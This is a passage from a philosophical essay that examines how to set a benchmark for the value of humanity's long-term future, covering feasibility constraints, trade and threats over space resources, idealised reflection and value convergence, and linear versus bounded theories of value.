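Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, split the question in two. An outcome is completely infeasible only if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature. Economic, institutional and cultural obstacles are soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out. One outcome is then more feasible than another if people who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes this as a conditional probability:

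feasibility of an outcome = P(outcome | best action)

The best action is the one, out of all those open to any person or organised group, that gives the outcome its best chance. Lawford-Smith assumes that the person or group acting will try, because she doesn't want to excuse people from doing things just because they refuse to. She still counts everyone else's motivation as a constraint. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let people leave North Korea, but much less feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to let them leave.

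Forethought's 99.99th percentile isn't conditional on anyone trying to bring about a particular future. Suppose governments would have a 60% chance of agreeing on an excellent set of rules for settling space if they all seriously tried, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will try. If there is no other way to get a future that good, its overall probability is 0.006%. That future is feasible on the trying test, but its probability is below the 0.01% needed to set a benchmark at the 99.99th percentile.

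If the agreement would lead to a future worth 100 units and the best likely alternative is worth 10, a world that ends up with 10 scores 10% on the trying test and 100% against the percentile. Doubting that people will try can raise the score, as other kinds of pessimism can.

The tests can also disagree the other way. A future that depends on a one-in-a-thousand stroke of luck is likely enough to set the percentile, but nobody who tried to bring it about would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

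Hamlin complains that the trying test leaves "trying" too vague. Someone might try to run 100 metres in a certain time by making a full effort on the day, or by training for years. Training might make the time achievable, but it would use up effort needed for other goals. Likewise, a civilisation might be able to achieve either perfect justice or rapid settlement of the galaxy, but not both.

### Assuming that nobody makes a serious effort

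Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* assesses how hard it is to reach a mostly-great future, assuming that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. This shows how large the range of mostly-great futures is, but not how likely people are to reach one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares the problem to building an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them.

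Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will make serious, coordinated efforts, and that a mostly-great future has a 50% chance of happening with those efforts and a 0.1% chance without them. The target is very narrow without those efforts, but the overall chance of hitting it is about 5%.

It would be a mistake to use the no-effort assumption for the benchmark too. If full use of the affectable universe had a 1% chance with serious efforts and a 1 in 100,000 chance without them, its overall probability would be about 0.1%, easily enough to set the 99.99th percentile. If we ignored the possibility of effort, full use would be too unlikely to set the benchmark, so the benchmark would fall and every other future would get a higher score.

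### Motivation as a limited resource

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, rejects the trying test's special treatment of motivation. He starts from economists' production possibility frontier, which shows every combination of goods an economy could produce with its labour, materials and technology. He then adds institutional capacity and motivation to the inputs. On his account, a state of affairs is feasible only if people could obtain enough of every input it requires.

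A society also has to obtain all the resources a reform needs at the same time. In Wiens's example, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, because building up one resource uses up others. The stock of resources can also grow over time. For example, a government can use schools and laws to make people more willing to cooperate.

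Wiens points out that even well-meaning people can lack the motivation to cooperate when the stakes are high and they can't be sure others will do their part. He thinks this happened when international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. It could also happen in space, where every government might prefer a fair division of the galaxy but rush to claim as much as it could because it didn't trust the others to wait. A fair division would be feasible on the trying test if the governments could act as one group, but infeasible on Wiens's account if they had no way of building enough trust.

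Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, describes a hypothetical case that supports taking motivation seriously. The swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he can't even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would easily succeed if he tried, so the trying test counts the rescue as feasible, which seems wrong to many people.

But Wiens acknowledges that his condition can't be the whole definition either. Southwood notes that someone could win ten lotteries in one day with the resources they have now, and nobody would call that feasible.

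### What can a group do with a tenth of the resources?

Suppose a civilisation has 100 equal units of resources, and value is linear. One group would put resources to the best possible use, which produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources. This group owns 10 units. Everyone else owns the other 90 and uses them in ways that have no value, good or bad.

The outcome is worth 10, which is 10% of what full use would achieve. If we treat the division of resources as fixed and leave out trade, the best achievable outcome is also worth 10, so the same world scores 100%.

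Trade can improve on this. Forethought expects future groups to still value different locations. Suppose one of the group's ten units is close to Earth. The group doesn't care where its resources are, but the other owners value a nearby unit as much as 11 distant ones. The group swaps its nearby unit for six distant ones and ends up with 15 units. The other owners also gain, because they give up six distant units for one they value as much as 11.

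They would give at most 11 distant units for the nearby one, so the group could get at most 10 − 1 + 11 = 20 units from the swap. The best outcome that the original division allows with trade is also worth 20.

| Outcome | Value | Score against full use | Score against the fixed division without trade | Score against the fixed division with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 10% | 100% | 50% |
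| One nearby unit for six distant ones | 15 | 15% | 150% | 75% |
| The same trade, followed by a carried-out threat | 5 | 5% | 50% | 25% |

(The last row assumes that the other owners use one unit of resources to carry out a threat, in a way that is ten times as bad as the group's use is good.)

The swap makes the outcome 50% more valuable whichever benchmark we use. But recognising that trade is possible lowers the original world's score from 100% to 50%, even if no one trades.

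### How far could trade go?

The gains would be far greater if the other owners were easy to satisfy. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want something like common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority. With 20 billion galaxies, the minority would get more than 99.99999999% of what it wanted, and the majority would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

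Two groups might also agree on what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that both value highly. If one group cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If the other owners in the earlier example agreed to switch to a use that the first group considered half as good as its own, the outcome would be worth 10 + 45 = 55 units without any resources changing hands.

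Forethought doubts this would work between two linear views that value the future as much as the present. Each would probably have a very specific idea of the best use, so a compromise might achieve little by either view's standards. If the first group thought the hybrid only 1% as good as its own use, the outcome would be worth 10.9 units instead of 55. Groups that seem similar can gain the least from a deal with each other. For example, two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

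When trade can't achieve much, the share a group starts with matters more. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people with approximately linear preferences will be ten times their share of the whole population. If the group in the example consisted of altruists who agreed with each other, and everyone with linear preferences had equal resources, the group would have to make up 1% of the whole population to control a tenth of those people's resources. The guess could easily be too high, because very rich people might develop linear preferences for selfish things, such as owning more galaxies than their rivals.

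These arguments have changed at least one headline figure. MacAskill used to give surviving futures an expected score below 1%. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, after considering how far people might come to agree about morality and how much they might achieve through trade.

### Threats, concentrated power and early claims

Forethought expects advanced AI to make trade easier by negotiating deals and enforcing contracts that nobody could break. But people could probably use the same technology to make threats they couldn't back out of. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources, and he would be worse off whether or not he agreed.

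Even rare threats could do great damage if it takes fewer resources to produce something terrible than something equally good. In the earlier example, the other owners spend only 1% of the civilisation's resources on carrying out a threat, which destroys two-thirds of the value that remained after the trade. Without the trade, the threat would have destroyed all of the value. Forethought admits that it hasn't looked into threats in much depth. Few people write about them publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

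Concentrated power is another danger, because the powerful might not include anyone who would use resources in the best way. Suppose one person in a hundred would do so. If millions of people share power, they will almost certainly include some of these people. If ten people chosen at random hold all the power, the chance that they include at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

On a linear view, concentrating power in ten rulers makes no difference to the expected score if nobody trades, since supporters control an average of 1% of resources either way. But if everyone else is easy to satisfy, a few supporters among millions could trade for almost everything, giving an expected score close to 100%. Under ten rulers the expected score would be about 10%, and it could be lower still, because people who seize power are not a random sample.

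Decision rules matter even when many people share power. A majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values enormously. In the example, banning the group's preferred use would reduce the outcome's value from 10 to 0, even though the group would still own a tenth of the resources.

The timing of a trade also matters, because people who are still fairly poor by cosmic standards might give up distant galaxies in return for comfort and security. Once they have all the comfort they want, they might start to want galaxies for themselves, and Forethought notes that they would then be much harder to satisfy.

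Forethought expects the first period of space settlement to determine who owns almost everything humanity will ever be able to reach. If AI greatly speeds up industry, this period could begin within years or decades. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a tiny number of people might end up with nearly all the resources. Equal shares for everyone alive would avoid this, but with little opportunity to trade, much would go to people who had no use for it or who used it to do harm. No rule would be acceptable to everyone, since some environmentalists would want most of the universe left untouched.

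### Does a fixed division excuse anyone?

There is a good case for measuring people against what their institutions allow. The group in the example uses everything it owns perfectly, so a score of 10% doesn't measure how well it has done. Brennan and Southwood warn that we may doubt that claims about what we ought to do have anything to do with us if they ignore what is feasible.

An institutional benchmark can also be a better guide to reform. Wiens uses the theory of second best from economics. If one condition for the ideal outcome is impossible to meet, meeting the others may no longer be best. Suppose that the ideal institutions would enforce every contract and prevent every threat. If institutions do neither, nobody trades or makes credible threats, and the outcome is worth, say, 10, compared with 15 if they do both. If they enforce contracts but can't prevent threats, they are closer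 to the ideal, but the outcome could be worth only 5, half as much as if they did neither.

An institutional benchmark can make a bad settlement look good. Suppose the group got only a tenth because of a scramble for resources that better rules could have prevented. If those rules could have led to full use, the benchmark before the scramble was 100 units, and the group's future scored 10%. After the scramble, trade can achieve at most 20 units, so the same future scores 50% only because most of what was achievable has been lost.

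Philosophers know this problem from cases of broken promises. Suppose Adams promises to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes away to see a film. By half past five, he can't keep his promise. If people ought to do only what is feasible, Adams seems to have escaped his obligation by making it impossible to fulfil. *Do Normative Facts Matter... to What is Feasible* (2020) accepts that we must treat our past actions as unchangeable when we choose what to do next, even if the resulting limits are our own fault.

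Brennan and Southwood reply that what someone ought to do now and how we should judge their conduct are separate questions, and that feasibility limits the answer to the second much less. Southwood later draws a similar distinction between deciding what to do and holding people accountable. On either approach, people living after the scramble should use the 20-unit benchmark to choose between trades and the 100-unit benchmark to judge the scramble. This seems right to me as bookkeeping, but it works only if everyone who quotes a score gives the date of its benchmark.

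The division also limits some people more than others. The group with a tenth can't take the rest, but the other owners could give it away. On Lawford-Smith's definition, full use is therefore feasible if the other owners form an organised group that could decide to do this, whether or not they are willing. If they are billions of separate people with no way of deciding anything together, she wouldn't count them as an agent. Southwood thinks this leaves out much of politics, where people often want to know whether a divided crowd could become united. He adds that good institutions sometimes develop gradually without anyone setting out to create them.

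Institutional limits also change. Lawford-Smith points out that a few hundred years ago, someone might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and we now know that it was. A benchmark for the next ten years can reasonably treat most of today's institutions as fixed. Over millions of years, the only fixed limits would be ones that nobody could ever undo, such as a permanent division of the galaxies. Wiens doubts that anyone can confidently estimate the feasibility frontier beyond the medium term, so a figure for what institutions could deliver over that long would be little more than a guess.

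## What if the benchmark is what we would choose after ideal reflection?

Two people could agree about which futures physics, probability and institutions allow and still disagree about which of those futures is best. One way to settle this is to set the benchmark at the future people would choose after ideal reflection. This works only if ideal reflection leads to a definite answer, and everyone can share a single benchmark only if they would all reach roughly the same answer.

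### What would humanity want if it knew more?

In an early proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) discusses what goal to give a very powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it's actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

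Yudkowsky would have the AI extend this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It would work out what people would want if they:

- knew more
- thought faster and more intelligently
- were more like the people they wish they were
- had grown up further together, influencing one another instead of deciding alone.

The third condition matters when a person's own desires conflict. Suppose Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI wouldn't count killing Steve as something Fred wants.

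The proposal is called "coherent" because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures would take more agreement than ruling out a narrow range. If near-best futures are as rare as Forethought believes, there might often be too little agreement for the AI to aim for one. Yudkowsky came to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's initial design, because they might make it too hard for people to adopt better rules.

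He wanted a safe starting point from which humanity could choose something else. He accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable answers, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That attitude is sensible for someone choosing an AI's goal, but it doesn't give us a benchmark, because a future could be a very nice place to live by every standard and still score 1% by some of them.

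### Taking centuries to decide

Ord wants people to do the reflecting themselves, rather than have an AI predict the results as in Yudkowsky's proposal. In *The Precipice*, he proposes a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would think carefully about what kind of future to create before committing itself to one. This is the second of three phases, coming after humanity reaches "existential security" and before it sets out to achieve its potential. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's description of existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low".

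The order of the phases matters a great deal. If extinction risk were still 10% per century, humanity would have only a 35% chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection. At 0.1% per century, the chance would be 99%. The galaxies lost in the meantime would hardly matter, because on Ord's figure of one part in five billion per year, a thousand years of delay would put one part in five million out of reach.

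A long reflection also requires cooperation that humanity has never managed. Everyone with the power to settle the matter early would have to hold back, including governments that expected to dislike the result. Any one of them could launch probes and claim the galaxies before the reflection ended. If people built very powerful AI before reflecting much, they would also need to avoid giving it goals that they couldn't later change.

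Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the wait but depends on the AI predicting what people would come to want. He says the attempt should fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict. There would then be no such benchmark, or at least none that anyone could find.

### How ideal is ideal?

A benchmark based on hypothetical reflection still needs an assumption about how far the reflection goes, even though nobody has to carry it out. That assumption can change which future counts as best. Suppose people would choose one future after a century of reflection and another after a million years. If the first is worth a twentieth of the second by the standards they would hold after a million years, it scores 100% against the century benchmark and 5% against the million-year benchmark.

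If ideal reflection means knowing everything relevant, no human brain could hold enough information to do it. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, which Forethought cites, Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being might recommend a future built around something Carlsmith can't understand, and he is unsure whether he should trust the recommendation or regard the being as an alien.

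Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. He would give distant wishes much less power to promote things than to prevent them. For example, if our unimaginably distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it's a good reason to fill everyone's life with them.

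This caution makes sense for an AI that might be wrong, but it means the most informed version of our wishes doesn't automatically set the goal. Someone has to decide how much distance is too much, just as someone estimating physical limits has to decide which engines to allow.

### Can anyone compare every possible life?

Philosophers faced a smaller version of this problem in defining what is good for one person. On a "full information" account, what is good for someone is whatever they would want for themselves if fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such accounts are unworkable.

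To compare two lives properly, an ideal adviser might need to know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways of getting this experience. In the first, the adviser lives through every life in turn and remembers them all. But memories of earlier lives could change what the later ones were like, since someone who remembered a thousand other lives couldn't experience knowing only one village.

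The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next. It would then experience each life as it really is, but might judge the same lives differently at different times. Combining these conflicting judgements would require a rule, and different rules could give different answers.

Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no moral theory could provide, and that we compare lives well enough in practice. For example, we need only a rough comparison to tell that reading a good book is better than being attacked by baboons. This is a good defence of using informed preferences to guide ordinary choices. It is less helpful for setting a benchmark if, as Forethought argues, slightly different ideas of the best life could lead to futures that are nearly worthless by each other's standards.

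Sobel accepts some idealisation. In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks our desires create value should want to correct those desires. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel answers that information helps people form desires about what an option would really be like. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream should rinse their mouth between tastings, even if only their own preference makes one flavour best for them.

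Sobel's answer gives a good reason to imagine people with more information. It doesn't obviously justify Yudkowsky's other conditions, such as making people more like the people they wish they were, because that changes the person who is judging.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Even with all the facts, people would have to decide how to reflect. They might trust their intuitions about particular cases or give them up for a simpler theory. The order in which they learned things might also affect their conclusions. Suppose a woman will both join a monastery and start a family. If she joins the monastery first, she will choose to devote herself to contemplation, but if she starts the family first, she will choose to devote herself to her family.

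Carlsmith looks for a way to choose between such procedures and finds problems with each option. The facts alone don't determine how much weight simplicity deserves. We could use whichever procedure a person favours now, but people are often torn about this, and their present preference might be mistaken. We could use the procedure they would favour after idealised reflection, but we would need to know which kind of reflection to idealise. Asking for a procedure that people would endorse after following it doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing could pass that test.

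He also considers a more relaxed response, that many reasonable procedures may lead to similar answers and that some vagueness may be tolerable where they don't. Nearly all the plausible versions of a person might agree that torturing cats is a mistake, even if they would build very different civilisations. That is enough agreement to reject many terrible futures, but a benchmark needs much more, because it requires people to agree on which futures are best.

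### What would people have to agree on?

Almost any two people want the same thing if we describe what they want loosely enough. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, compares two people who both want to listen to music with two who both want to play the same Rolling Stones album very loudly. He calls the first agreement thin and the second thick. Everyone might come to want a good life for future people, but that goal is too thin for us to score futures against it.

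Sobel was responding to the philosopher Michael Smith, who thought there was reason to expect fully rational people to converge in their desires. Smith could allow for differences of taste, since a beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a wine bar. Sobel points out that convergence would also require people to agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes and which are ideals, and to share all the ideals. Many people who oppose cruelty, for example, want to avoid it even if they come to enjoy it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says his original account of how reason can criticise what we want for its own sake was wrong, though he offers another he finds more promising.

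Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would be strongly motivated to act on it. It assumes fairly good conditions, in which the best futures are still within reach. If people would converge in this way, even a global dictator might eventually discover what was best and try to bring it about. Forethought found that a surprising number of its early readers believed this.

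### Does existing agreement point the way?

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought argues that this agreement shows little about what people ultimately value, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support better hospitals. But with far more advanced technology, the first might want to create a state of pure bliss in which there are hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

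People also gain from agreeing with their neighbours. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but the US government put intense pressure on it to end the practice. In 1890 the church's president reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Forethought's other reply is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement could disappear as they reflect more. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. This comparison depends on reflection being at least partly a random walk. If people were walking towards the same landmark, going further would bring them together.

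Past moral progress might be evidence of such a landmark. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved greatly, and values in many countries have become broadly more liberal. Forethought answers that modern people would naturally approve of the values they grew up with. Values might have developed differently if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values might also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could end when human labour no longer has economic value.

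The trend also looks less steady by some moral standards. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become much smaller. Forethought calculates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms.

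Even real progress might not continue. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this. People might also design digital minds that never complain about being servants.

### What if everyone had a superintelligent adviser?

Advanced AI could remove many causes of disagreement. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may really disagree about what would happen if it were legal, and an AI adviser could help them find out. Others might be making mistakes they would recognise as soon as someone pointed them out. Forethought expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, some lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

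It still argues that this is unlikely to lead most people to the same views. People who start with different values and trust different ways of reflecting could disagree without making any errors. Many would also refuse to reflect without limits. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask for help achieving the goals they already have, and most people might use AI in the same way.

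Some people wouldn't act on the results of ideal reflection even if they believed them. If you learned that after countless years of moral reflection you would stop giving your partner's interests any special importance, you would probably still buy them a birthday present. This example supports Forethought's doubt about motivation, but it also raises doubts about the benchmark, because people who reject what their ideal selves want may be failing to follow their own values or may have good reason not to accept those selves as an authority.

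### Would it help if morality were objective?

Forethought considers careful people more likely to converge if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, but it expects those truths to seem very strange to most people. People might believe them without wanting to act on them, much as some people accept that they should give more to charity and still don't. If believing a moral truth always brings some motivation to act on it, people might avoid learning truths that would demand too much of them.

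If there are no objective moral truths, the best aim for each person might depend on what they would want after reflecting in their own way. The gap between morality and motivation is then much smaller, but there is less reason to expect people to agree. Someone could reply that there is one objectively correct way to reflect, but Forethought finds this hard to reconcile with the suspicion of objective morality that leads people to base what is best on their own reflection.

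Agreeing on a broad moral theory wouldn't be enough for people to reach the same answer. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about what happiness is. They would also have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Some of these experiences may be unlike anything humans have felt. Forethought compares agreeing on all of this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

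### The case for convergence

A good case for convergence must explain what would lead people to the same view. Perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for any other, so people who understand all the arguments tend to accept it. Yudkowsky designed his proposal to find such arguments if they exist, although he thought it unlikely that a single moral theory would convince everyone.

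We might also learn what is valuable by experiencing it. Forethought takes seriously the view that goodness is a property of some conscious experiences, and that having such an experience makes people more likely to believe it is good. Two utilitarians with different ideas of happiness could then gradually come to agree by trying more kinds of experience. But a powerful drug might also make people believe that its effects were supremely good, so supporters of this view need a way to tell insight from addiction.

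Wealth might solve part of the motivation problem. Most people soon get less out of extra spending on themselves, so if they became billions of times richer, they could spend most of their money on doing good even if they only weakly wanted to. Patient altruists might also save more than other people and gradually come to own a larger share of total wealth.

The evidence from today's very rich people is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires' wealth would produce about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. But billionaires are poor compared with the people in this argument, and they give without long reflection. The larger problem is that some people might have selfish or ideological goals that no amount of wealth could satisfy.

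If arguments or experiences can lead people to the same answer, they might lead aliens and AI systems to it too. Forethought therefore thinks that broad convergence and almost no convergence are both more plausible than convergence among humans alone. It recommends acting mainly as if convergence is broad, partly because one person can achieve more in that case.

Its example begins in a world with almost no convergence, where the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if you had all the power. You could raise this to a millionth by becoming a hundred times more powerful. In a world with broad convergence, the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures have an expected score of 10%. You would gain about as much there by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000.

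These sums compare fractions of two different benchmarks. Without convergence, 100% means your own ideal, and with convergence, it means an ideal that many kinds of minds would share. We can compare the gains only after deciding how much the two ideals are worth relative to each other. MacAskill says he would probably care more about what happened on a cosmic scale if convergence were broad, which gives him another reason to focus on that case.

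### Two ideals for the same universe

Suppose a civilisation controls a fixed amount of resources, and value is linear. If its people reflected by giving the most weight to simple principles, they would choose to fill the universe with a single kind of intense bliss. If they instead gave the most weight to their intuitions about particular cases, they would choose a varied civilisation of explorers, artists and friends. Whichever way they reflected, they would judge the other future to be worth only 1% as much as the one they chose.

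| Use of resources | Score after simplicity-first reflection | Score after intuition-first reflection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for bliss | 100% | 1% | 50.5% |
| All for the varied civilisation | 1% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Half for each | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

How much value the bliss future achieves depends on the reflection procedure, so anyone giving a single figure has to name the procedure. People would say that it achieved everything possible after simplicity-first reflection, but after intuition-first reflection they would prefer a 2% chance of the varied civilisation and a 98% chance of extinction to guaranteed universal bliss.

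The average of 50.5% is useful if there is a correct way to reflect and people think each procedure is equally likely to be the correct one. It is then the score they should expect. (They would still have to decide whether 100% on one scale is worth as much as 100% on the other, a problem that also arises when people average across moral theories.)

If no procedure is correct, they have nothing to be uncertain about, and the average only summarises the disagreement. It also hides how different the three futures are. Dividing the resources achieves about half of the benchmark by either standard. Using them all for bliss gives the same average, but achieves all of the benchmark by one standard and almost none by the other. Trade, or a use of resources that people would value after either kind of reflection, might do better than any of the three.

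If nothing does better, 50.5% is also the highest achievable average. If we made that the benchmark, all three futures would score 100%.

The average falls as we add procedures that lead to different ideals. If there are n of them, and each ideal future scores 1% by every other standard, a civilisation that perfectly achieves one ideal has an average score of

1% + 99% / n

With ten procedures this is 10.9%, and with a hundred it is about 2%. A forecast that humanity will achieve about a tenth of what it could might therefore mean that people fail badly by every standard, or that they do perfectly by one standard out of ten.

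The result also depends on how we count procedures. Suppose simplicity-first reflection comes in a thousand-year version and a million-year version, and both lead people to choose bliss. If we count them separately and give all three procedures equal weight, the bliss future's average rises from 50.5% to 67%, while the varied civilisation's falls to 34%. Someone who wanted a higher score for bliss could raise it further by adding more versions.

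Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If the civilisation wasted half its resources and used the rest for bliss, one score would fall from 100% to 50% and the other from 1% to 0.5%. People would regret the waste whichever way they reflected.

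## Does the theory of value decide how much feasibility matters?

The size of the reachable universe sets the benchmark if value keeps rising in step with resources, but if value levels off early, it hardly matters whether humanity could reach one galaxy or 20 billion. In the most technical part of *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that very few plausible theories of value would make a mostly-great future easy to reach.

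Under a fussy theory of value, mostly-great futures are very rare unless people seriously aim for them. Many likely futures come close to the benchmark under an easygoing theory. This may be because moral mistakes reduce value only slightly, or because a small share of the available resources is enough to achieve most of the value.

### Linear views need nearly everything to go right

On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value to the total, whatever happens elsewhere. A civilisation's score is therefore the share of reachable resources it uses, multiplied by how good its uses are compared with the best possible use. A civilisation that flourished only in the Milky Way, one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, would score at most one part in 20 billion. One that used 60% of all reachable resources 60% as well as possible would score 36%, which is too low to count as mostly great.

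MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many civilisations would score close to 60% for quality. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are many times better than almost all the others. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with something a thousandth as good as the best use would score 0.1%, but it would be worth as much as 20 million flourishing Milky Ways.

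The evidence for fat tails is suggestive at best. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are all fat-tailed, but none of these is valuable in itself. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that both men were probably exaggerating. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but intensity may not be the same as value.

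They also argue more generally that if regions contribute independently, the best outcome repeats the single most valuable arrangement of matter as many times as possible. There are astronomically many possible arrangements, so people who weren't looking for the best one would be unlikely to find it. This shows that the best use is hard to hit exactly, but whether the alternatives are less than half as good still depends on the tail.

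MacAskill and Moorhouse add that anyone unsure about the tail should expect a fat one, because a mixture of thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions is fat-tailed. That is true, but it doesn't make mostly-great futures rare. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best use is only 1.5 times as good as a typical one, and a 50% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. In the first case, a civilisation that used every galaxy in a typical way would score 67%. That civilisation would therefore have a 50% chance of being mostly great against the well-informed benchmark the essay adopts. Uncertainty about the tail makes the argument robust only if the reader's own distribution sets the benchmark.

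Even a classical utilitarian might not value resources linearly in practice. For example, someone who hoped to produce infinite value would try the most promising method first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such a person would still want the future directed at something very specific, so the view would remain fussy.

### Why value might have a ceiling

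Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is roughly 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 10²² stars in the affectable universe, and common-sense utopia has only one of them, so on a linear view it has at most about 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future.

A bounded view can avoid this. On such a view, quantity can also make up for poor quality. If people use resources a thousandth as well as possible, they may still get close to the ceiling by using a thousand times as much. Whether a bounded view is easygoing depends on what the ceiling applies to and how the view counts bad things.

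### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

A ceiling on value most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations, in which case humanity would change the total by only a tiny proportion. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that these views are linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

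Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone in them. Suppose N individuals with average wellbeing c exist whatever we do, and humanity adds m people with average wellbeing w. The overall average changes by

m(w − c) / (N + m)

When N is much larger than m, this is almost exactly m(w − c) / N, so adding twice as many people makes twice the difference. They prove that the same holds for "variable value" views, where each extra person adds less value than the one before.

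The result depends on how large N is. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived on Earth. That is far more than the 10¹⁴ future people Newberry expects if humanity stays on Earth, but far fewer than the 10²⁷ he allows for the Solar System. The table uses average utilitarianism to score his futures relative to his figure of 10⁴⁵ lives for the affectable universe. The scores assume that the background population has zero average wellbeing and that all the new people are equally happy.

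| Future | Background of 5 × 10²⁰ animals | Background of 10⁶⁰ aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, 10¹⁴ lives | 0.00002% | 10⁻³¹ |
| Solar System, 10²⁷ lives | 99.99995% | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Milky Way, 10³⁶ lives | almost 100% | 10⁻⁹ |

The last column matches a linear view. If only Earth's animals are in the background, filling the Solar System would achieve nearly everything, and being able to go further would hardly matter. Someone who holds this theory therefore can't tell how important distant galaxies are without knowing how many aliens there are.

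How well the aliens live also matters. If their average wellbeing is 10 and people in common-sense utopia have a wellbeing of 8, adding those people lowers the average, so common-sense utopia scores worse than extinction. Tarsney and Thomas say the average in advanced alien civilisations could be very high, very low or anything in between.

One response is to ignore everyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead people who share a theory but live at different times to work against one another.

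MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument from small changes has an exception too. It requires the curve to be nearly straight over the range that humanity can affect, which doesn't follow from humanity being a small part of the universe. In the earlier example of a bounded view, each happy planet closes half of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 100 units. If aliens have already settled a thousand planets, the gap is tiny, but humanity's first planet still closes half of it, and ten planets close 99.9%. One planet therefore scores the same against a benchmark of ten as it did in an empty universe. Exponential curves like this are a special case, but economists often use them, and the essay doesn't explain why a bounded view couldn't take this form.

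### A ceiling on what humanity contributes

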